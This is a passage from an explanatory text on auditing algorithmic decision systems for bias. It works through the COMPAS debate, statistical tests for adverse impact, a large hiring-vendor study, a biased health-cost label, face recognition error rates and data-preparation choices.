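ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior offenses and later reoffending, Black defendants were also 45% more likely to get such a score.

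Northpointe replied that the journalists had used the wrong measure. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend and can only act on the score, so a higher-risk rating should mean about the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did well by that standard. Chouldechova found its scores approximately calibrated, with predictive parity at ProPublica's threshold and above.

ProPublica answered that Northpointe was taking its customers' perspective, and that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals see the matter differently. Someone who would not have reoffended gains nothing from knowing that the score is equally reliable for other people.

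Much of the gap in false positives follows from the different base rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black ones, the white FPR would be about 27% by Chouldechova's identity, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The gap can still do harm. If a higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants who would not reoffend, because the share who receive that rating is 21 percentage points higher.

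Some critics said that ProPublica had set the threshold too low. Chouldechova tried a higher one and still found large differences in error rates, as the identity predicts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a more serious problem, a data-processing error that had kept too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

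The base rates may also be inaccurate. "Reoffended" here means that police arrested the person again, so Northpointe's predictive parity is parity in predicting arrests. ProPublica quotes researchers who suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measures of true reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing.

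The two sides disagreed about which mistakes matter most, so correct data alone could not have settled the argument. An employer also has to decide which mistakes matter most, and should probably do so before seeing the results, when nobody yet knows which measure makes the model look good. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

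### Chance and small groups

Even a fair process will rarely select exactly equal shares of two groups. If an employer interviews 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.60, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 0.80. A significance test estimates how easily chance alone could produce a gap of a given size. For selection rates the usual choice is the two-proportion z-test:

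z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference when the groups have the same underlying rate. If they do, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, and testers conventionally call such a result statistically significant.

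With 10 men and 10 women, z is 0.9. For the 500 men and 300 women in the test set, p̂ is 362 ÷ 800 and z is about 5, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. The gap in TPR has a z of 3.1, which is lower partly because it involves only the 250 men and 120 women with good ratings. Measures of error often need more data than selection rates for this reason.

The four-fifths rule and the z-test measure different things, so either can flag a gap that the other misses. An employer that selects 50% of 20,000 men and 48% of 20,000 women has an impact ratio of 0.96 but a z of 4, so the difference is small but almost certainly real. If an employer instead selects 50% of a very large group of men and 40% of women, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but z doesn't reach 1.96 until there are nearly 100 women. A result that isn't significant in a small group is therefore weak evidence of equal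 treatment.

### Intersections and many comparisons

Checking sex and race separately can miss disparities affecting people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose an employer considers 100 people in each of four groups and selects 70 white men, 62 white women, 62 Black men and 50 Black women. The selection rates are 66% for men and 56% for women, a ratio of 0.85. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 66% and 56%, so both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule. But Black women's selection rate is only 0.71 times white men's, a statistically significant gap.

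Each further division leaves fewer people in every group and adds more comparisons, some of which will show a disparity by chance. If an employer tests 100 jobs at the 5% level and none has a real disparity, it should still expect about five significant results. Comparing each group with the one selected at the highest rate adds to these false disparities, because that group's rate may be high partly by chance.

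The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits false alarms. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. The tester then flags the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, along with all those before it.

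Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the correction flags the first three jobs. Without it, the tester would also have flagged the job at 0.045. Under standard assumptions, the method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to at most 5%. But it can miss some real disparities, especially in small groups.

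### Averages that hide a disparity

Combining several jobs gives larger groups and more reliable statistics, but it can also conceal what happens in each job. Suppose an employer uses one model for warehouse jobs and another for jobs in finance:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 0.71, against A |
| Finance | 480 of 800 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50, against B |
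| Both jobs | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 0.94 |

The combined figures easily pass the four-fifths rule, and the difference between 58% and 62% is not statistically significant (z = 1.8). Yet each job fails the rule on its own, with a z above 5 in both cases. The disparities run in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel out in the combined figures, but applicants from group B are still at a disadvantage in finance.

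Averaging across jobs can also create a disparity that neither job has. If the warehouse model selected 70% of each group and the finance model selected 30% of each, the combined rates would be 38% for group A and 62% for group B, because most of group A applied for the finance jobs and most of group B for the warehouse jobs. The employer might still want to know why the groups tend to apply for different jobs, but changing the models wouldn't close the gap.

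### Adverse impact in 4.2 million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found disparities in real screening decisions that were not visible in averages. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company that builds hiring models for large employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

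Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average it did not recommend about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to look at these because they received some 2,400 applications per position.

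pymetrics took steps to prevent adverse impact. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe an audit they carried out in 2020. pymetrics paid for it through a grant to their university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The models did not use race or sex as inputs. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tried it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group, and rejected it if any impact ratio fell below 0.8. The auditors confirmed that the code did this, and they could not get a biased model past the check by manipulating the employees' data.

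Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The ratio of each group's rate to the white rate is well above 0.8, in line with an earlier study by the company's own researchers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling positions is wrong because the US guidelines apply the 0.8 threshold to each job. They therefore tested positions separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

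| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 39,986 of their applications, or 26% of the total, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If pymetrics had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have gone forward. That implies an average gap in recommendation rates of about 29 percentage points, far larger than it appears from the overall figures. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 115,317 applications, and the shortfall was 29,320.

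The correction removes 54 of the 136 positions flagged for Black applicants and nearly all of those flagged for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main result but note that the uncorrected ones may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only field where the combined ratio for any racial group fell below 0.8.

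Sex alone made little difference, with 17 positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men. The results for Black applicants were worse when applicants were divided by both race and sex. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions that showed adverse impact on Black women, and Black men sent 35% of theirs to positions that showed it on Black men. Some of this increase probably comes from the method, because the highest selection rate among many small groups tends to exceed the highest among a few large ones. The company's pre-release check did not cover combinations of race and sex. Wilson and colleagues had agreed to leave them out of the audit because the EEOC did not treat them as protected categories.

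### Why the vendor's check did not prevent it

pymetrics tested its models on a balanced group of past players, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who actually applied for each job. A model can select similar shares of Black and white players from a general database and very different shares from the applicants to a particular engineering job. Wilson and colleagues had warned that a bias group unlike the real applicants could make the check misleading. They took some comfort from the company's claim that it also retested models after release and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit that process.

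In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it conducted "frequent checks" on deployed models because the applicant pool could strongly affect the results. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine why so many positions showed adverse impact despite these checks. Retesting takes time, and a model may process thousands of applications before enough people have reported their race to reveal a gap. The company might also have calculated its figures differently. Whatever the reason, an employer that buys such a model should ask for results on its own applicants for each job.

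### What the hiring data leave uncertain

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, in some cases because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues didn't try to guess the missing data. They expect their results to understate the total harm, because they couldn't count affected people who hadn't reported their race or test positions where too few applicants had reported it. This is plausible for the number of people affected but less clear for the 10.6%, because the positions they could test may differ from the others, and people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

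The researchers also had no information about how well anyone would have done the job, so they could calculate selection rates but not true positive rates, false positive rates or calibration. They couldn't tell whether the models rejected capable Black applicants more often than capable white ones, or whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available. The findings don't establish that any employer broke the law. Many applicants lived outside the United States, in countries where the four-fifths rule does not apply. The study covers only one vendor, which assessed applicants with games, so its figures may not carry over to systems that read résumés.

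Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people were being rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Because some positions are more selective than others, the researchers calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate. The share of people rejected everywhere exceeded that baseline for every number of applications they examined. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

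One reason is that applicants could normally play the games only once in 330 days, so different models judged them on the same results. A few models, 42 in all, also served more than one employer. The researchers then asked pymetrics to run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939. Each of them received a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs with some connection to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

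For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is limited because the fictitious applicants had deliberately similar qualifications. Real applicants differ, and some would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately and well. The data therefore show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor. An employer testing its own model could not detect this clustering, because it has no record of what happened to its applicants elsewhere.

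## Choosing what to predict and whose data to learn from

The employer trained its model to predict managers' ratings, but it could have used sales figures, length of service or punctuality instead. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives punctuality as an example of a label that can do harm. If a company defines good employees as those who are rarely late, and people from immigrant families tend to live further from work, the model will put people from these families at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

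An ordinary test cannot show that a label is a bad measure of what it stands for, because the test records use the same label. For example, a model that predicts punctuality as a stand-in for good work could be right about 90% of the test records whether or not punctual people did better work.

### A health program that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

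The researchers had the tool's inputs, scores and label, along with the medical records of patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The patients included 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the researchers classed as white. The tool used one year's insurance claims to score each patient for the next year, and did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

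The program was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool was trained to predict total medical spending. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A tester who checked the tool's calibration against spending would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure, the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. These counts depend on what doctors diagnose, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anemia.

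The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and child care, as well as patients' distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

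To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3% of the remaining patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs in this top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
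| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness but about a quarter less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could still defend predicting cost, although the researchers note that these programs work mostly by preventing emergencies and do not reduce costs overall.

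A more widely quoted result comes from a separate simulation, in which the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above that threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They measured sickness by the illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict. No real model would have that information in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

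Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have made 26.9% of them Black.

### What has happened since

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training process stayed the same. This was a trial, and the researchers described releasing an improved product as a goal for a later round of development.

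US regulators have since made users of such tools partly responsible for checking them. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* says they must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use these tools. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the rule covers both software and paper flowcharts, including tools that recommend care or disease management. The tool in the 2019 study seems to fit that description.

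A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among them and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The American College of Radiology notes that the health department's plans for enforcing the rule are unclear, because the department has reorganized and removed several online resources on compliance.

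### Tracing a label back to the goal

A tester can look for the same kind of fault elsewhere by listing the steps between the goal and the recorded label. At each step, the tester asks whom the records might leave out or describe less accurately. For the hiring model, the list might look like this:

| Step | Possible gap in the record |
|---|---|
| The employer hires the applicant | Rejected applicants never get a rating |
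| The employee does good work | Some people get worse shifts or sales areas, so they have less to show for it |
| The manager notices | Night staff and remote staff are less visible |
| The manager gives a rating | The manager may hold women to a higher standard |
| The employer files the rating after a year | People who left early, or were on leave, may have none |

Researchers call the first of these problems selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparity only among accepted people, and proposes using a model to predict the missing outcomes. This lets a tester include everyone, but if that model has learned only from people the employer hired, it may be badly wrong about the kinds of people the employer usually rejects.

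The list suggests where to look, but the employer needs a second measure of good work to find out whether a gap matters. It could take work samples from 300 employees, remove the names and have assessors grade them. If women who scored 0.55 did work as good as men who scored 0.65, the ratings probably understate women's ability. Promotions would be a poor second measure if the same managers decided them.

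The second measure doesn't have to cover everyone. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest collecting the true outcome for a smaller group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available health data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the cost case.

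Developers sometimes try to correct a model by forcing its error rates to be equal across groups during training, but this does not fix a bad label. In lending examples, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that fairness constraints fail when they depend on a mismeasured label.

### How a small group gets neglected

Even when the labels are accurate, a model can perform poorly for people who are scarce in the training data. Suppose the employer has 1,000 records, 950 from people educated in the country and 50 from people educated abroad, and the learning algorithm is choosing between two rules. Rule 1 is correct for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, perhaps because it relies on grades that mean something different abroad. Rule 2 is correct for 88% of the first group and 90% of the second.

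Mistakes under rule 1 = 950 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.40 = 95 + 20 = 115

Mistakes under rule 2 = 950 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.10 = 114 + 5 = 119

An algorithm that minimizes total mistakes picks rule 1, even though rule 1 is wrong about foreign-educated people four times as often as rule 2. It picks rule 1 whenever foreign-educated people make up less than one-sixteenth of the records. Having ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the choice. If the employer counted each foreign-educated person's record twice, the total mistakes would be 135 for rule 1 and 124 for rule 2, and the algorithm would pick rule 2.

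The calculation depends on the two groups needing different rules. When one rule suits both, leaving a group out may do little harm. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets, including income and credit records and chest and skin images. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept its members in the test set, and measured the gap in true positive rates between the groups.

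Removing the group completely produced a statistically significant increase in the gap in only two of eight comparisons. In the chest X-rays, the gap between men and women rose from 1 to 6 percentage points. Incorrect labels widened the gap more. In the X-ray data, it rose to 9 points when the researchers changed 20% of women's positive labels to negative, and to 48 when they changed all of them.

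Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasized underrepresentation in training data. They also say that adding a group with slightly biased labels can be worse than leaving it out. Their evidence for the second claim is weaker, because most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. They also treated the datasets' original labels as correct. Still, the results suggest that an employer should check how managers rated foreign-educated staff before collecting more of those ratings. Either way, the employer needs enough of these staff in the test set to measure how well the model works for them.

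### Face analysis, then and now

The most famous test for neglected groups is *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018). It examined programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a photographed person was male or female. Existing collections of test photos contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers assembled photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

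All three companies released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The original test measured only the programs' outputs, so it could not show how much of the problem came from the training photos.

Police use a different technology, face recognition, which searches a database for a particular person. In 2019 NIST found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches can be more common for a group that is underrepresented in the training images. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit, so more varied training data would not fix every disparity.

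Current systems vary a great deal. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec software in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by ethnicity and sex, for the faces of 401 volunteers. When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The disparities appeared when the volunteer was not there and the software should have returned nobody. With a match threshold of 0.8, it returned at least one wrong person in these shares of searches:

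| Person searched for | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The combined figure for Black people greatly understates the problem for Black women. A false match harms someone already in the database, because the police may wrongly investigate them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to such errors as of March 2026.

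The police database was running version 5.5 of the software, although version 5.9 was available. Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Using a threshold of 0.9 was another option, since the laboratory found no false positives at that setting. However, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

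Two newer systems did better. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the Idemia algorithm chosen for a new national service can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 people on the list, the software recognized 89% of the people on the list who passed and gave a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 of the others. The laboratory found no significant differences between demographic groups at that setting, but it did find some at a threshold of 50. Only three volunteers triggered a false alert at 55, even with a watchlist ten times as long, so the test could easily have missed a moderate disparity.

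### Deleting the protected attribute

The common proposal to remove race or sex from a model's inputs may not prevent discrimination. The health tool had no race input, but its scores still put Black patients at a disadvantage. Other inputs can act as proxies that carry much of the same information.

Suppose the employer has records for 500 men and 500 women who do equally good work, but managers rate 60% of the men and only 40% of the women as good. The employer removes sex from the data and keeps a feature showing whether someone has an employment gap. 25 of the men and 150 of the women have a gap, which has no effect on their work or ratings. Of the 175 people with a gap, 75 have a good rating (15 men and 60 women), or 43%. Of the 825 without one, 425 have a good rating, or 52%. A model that has only this feature will learn to give lower scores to people with gaps. It will reproduce part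 of the managers' bias against women and also penalize the few men with gaps.

The proxy may look like a sensible measure of something else. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of using days worked in the past three years to represent job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

Testers can measure how much information about the protected attribute remains in the other inputs by training a second model to predict the attribute from them. Ceccon and colleagues did this and calculated the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They got 0.93 for sex in a widely used income dataset and 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays, but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data. Biased labels generally widened the gap between groups most where the proxies were strongest. The researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time in two datasets, and the effect of biased labels shrank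 in both.

Removing inputs can even make a model more accurate at predicting the outcome people care about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offenses than the other, because police there catch a larger share of offenses. Yet a model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will give that person a higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested.

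They found a similar effect in a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another to predict it from 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic illnesses and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

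Deleting the attribute can do harm, however. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults. A family history of the disease predicted cancer among white participants but not among Black participants, probably because Black participants' family histories were less complete. A model without race lowered the predicted risk equally for everyone with no known family history, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, although overall AUC improved only from 0.606 to 0.613.

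In the health-cost data, the label was biased, and demographic inputs could help the model predict that bias. In the cancer data, the problem was an input that was less reliable for one group, and including race let the model adjust for this. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help when the label is biased, so a developer should check the label before adding it.

Testers need the protected attribute even if the model doesn't use it. Without it, they can't calculate selection rates or error rates by group, and Obermeyer and colleagues could not have compared Black and white patients with equal scores. US law restricts the use of such attributes in decisions, but *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers can use them to evaluate models without making them inputs. The paper describes an investigation of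 the lender Upstart, in which a civil rights law firm tested many combinations of inputs and measured the racial disparity each one produced. The firm found a less discriminatory model with somewhat lower performance, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model by the time it ended.

The employer could do the same by storing applicants' sex and race in a separate file that its testers can read but the scoring program cannot.

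## Preparing the data

Testers could also use the separate file of applicants' sex and race to check the preparation script, which can favor one group without reading either attribute. Applicants leave questions blank and describe their jobs in words, and the script has to turn the blanks and descriptions into numbers. Developers often decide how to do this with a line of code or a library's default setting. Black and colleagues found about 300 papers on fairness problems in the pipeline, but no tool that shows developers how their preparation choices affect different groups.

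### Incomplete records

The simplest way to deal with blanks like Ana's missing dates is to drop incomplete records. Suppose the employer has 1,000 past records, and women left dates blank more often than men, perhaps because more of them had moved in and out of work. Suppose also that most of these women turned out to be good at the job:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 600 | 400 |
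| Rated good | 300 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Incomplete records | 30 | 80 |
| Rated good among the incomplete | 15 | 60 |
| Records left after dropping | 570 | 320 |
| Rated good among those left | 285 (50%) | 140 (44%) |

Dropping the incomplete records removes 5% of the men and 20% of the women. Women's share of the data only falls from 40% to 36%, which may do little harm in itself. The six-point gap in good ratings that the model now learns from is more worrying. Men and women started with the same share of good ratings, so the script created the entire gap. If the test set goes through the same script, it will contain nobody with a blank date, and the test score won't measure how well the model works for applicants like Ana.

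Real data have similar patterns. Researchers often test models on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records, by predicting who earns more than $50,000. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that native country was four times as likely to be missing from these records for non-white people as for white people. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022) describes a US survey of high-school students and their parents. The parents' answers had 6–7% more missing values for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students than for white and Asian students. The difference was 15% on questions about a second caregiver, because more of these students lived with a single parent. Many of those blanks were correct, since there was no second caregiver to describe.

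*Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) examined the Adult and COMPAS datasets and a list of Titanic passengers. In all three, a statistical test ruled out values being missing purely at random. The gap between groups in favorable outcomes was usually smaller among the incomplete records, so dropping them tends to widen the gap in the remaining data, as in the table above. Yet the common software libraries for measuring fairness either deleted incomplete rows or columns or expected users to have removed the missing values already.

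The alternative is to fill in, or impute, the blanks. Suppose the men in the example have an average of 10 years' experience and the women 6. The average over the 890 complete records is about 8.6 years. If the script inserts that figure, a woman with a blank gets about 2.6 years too many on average, and a man gets 1.4 too few. For each group,

average squared error = variance within the group + (group average − value filled in)²

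Imputation errors can differ between groups because the groups have different averages or because one group varies more. The errors also depend on each group's share of the missing values, which affects which imputed value fits best. Jeong and colleagues prove that no imputation method is fair for every prediction task. They also show that a disparity can grow if the live system fills in missing values differently from how the developers did during training.

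Using a separate average for each sex would reduce the error, but the script would have to use each applicant's sex, which the law may not allow. The script could instead treat "date missing" as a separate category. Jeong and colleagues built decision trees that do this and also limit disparities. On three real datasets, the trees compared well with fairness methods that needed imputed data. However, 80 of the 110 people with blank dates are women, so the new category could act as a proxy for sex.

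### Categories, bins and new features

The script also has to encode categories, such as an applicant's industry, as numbers. One method numbers them alphabetically: banking 1, care 2, retail 3. A simple model with one weight for this feature can only raise or lower the score steadily from banking to retail. If applicants from care do best, the model cannot learn this and will underrate them, and most of them may be women. One-hot encoding avoids the false order by giving each industry its own yes-or-no column, but a feature with hundreds of categories then needs hundreds of columns.

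Binning replaces exact values with ranges. If a script sorts experience into 0–4 years, 5–9 years and 10 or more, someone who spent one of their five years in work on parental leave falls into the lowest bin, along with people who have never worked. Developers may bin values to reduce the influence of extreme cases or to protect privacy, and they may not think of it as a choice that affects fairness.

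Developers also create features. One program for predicting who survived the Titanic extracts titles such as "Mr", "Mrs" and "Dr" from passengers' names to capture social status, but most titles also reveal sex. Biswas and Rajan (2021) found in *Fair Preprocessing* that this step produced a large disparity between men and women.

### The removal test

It is hard to guess which step causes a disparity. Black and colleagues describe a class of 37 graduate students who struggled to name plausible causes for harms they had identified themselves, even though all of them had taken a machine-learning course.

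Biswas and Rajan propose measuring a step's effect by taking it out. The tester trains the pipeline twice on the same data, once with the step and once without it, and runs both versions on the same test records. The tester then looks at the people whose decisions differ and counts how many gained a favorable decision because of the step and how many lost one. For groups A and B,

effect of the step = (gained − lost in A) ÷ (people in A) − (gained − lost in B) ÷ (people in B)

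A positive result means the step favors group A. Some steps, such as encoding, cannot be left out, so the tester replaces them with another method. This form of the test doesn't require knowing the right decision, because it only compares two versions of the pipeline. Biswas and Rajan also define forms that use the labels to compare true positive rates and other error rates.

The main example uses the German Credit dataset to predict whether bank customers are good credit risks. The pipeline has two preparation steps. One compresses the features into two combined numbers, and the other, feature selection, keeps the six features most closely related to the label. Women's approval rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than men's with both steps and 11.7 points lower without them.

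Biswas and Rajan then removed only the feature selection and found that this step had changed the decision from good credit to bad for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. If nobody's decision changed in the other direction, the step hurt both groups but hurt men more, for an effect of −1.1 − (−3.6) = 2.5 percentage points in women's favor. The pipeline looked fair overall partly because this effect offset a disparity in men's favor that arose elsewhere.

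The formula's result equals the approval gap with the step minus the gap without it. The list of changed decisions is useful because many decisions can change while the totals stay the same. For example, a step that takes interviews from 20 women and gives them to 20 other women has an effect of zero, even though it changes the outcome for 40 women. Retraining can also change some decisions by itself, so Biswas and Rajan ran each of their main comparisons ten times.

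They applied the test to 69 steps in 37 pipelines, which used five datasets and came mostly from Kaggle, a website where people share code and compete to build accurate models. In the Titanic pipelines, dropping incomplete rows introduced bias, while filling in the missing values was fairer. Adding or removing records to balance the outcomes caused the largest disparities of any kind of step. Feature selection also often increased disparities, but a milder method that removes only features whose link to the label could be due to chance had little effect. Rescaling was usually harmless.

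These tendencies don't hold for every pipeline. The same rescaling step favored different groups in two German Credit pipelines that used different learning algorithms. The script in the COMPAS pipeline filtered out a larger share of men than of women, but none of the effects Biswas and Rajan measured there reached 0.005. Losing a larger share of one group's records is therefore a reason to run the removal test, but it doesn't prove that decisions changed.

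### Trying every combination of choices

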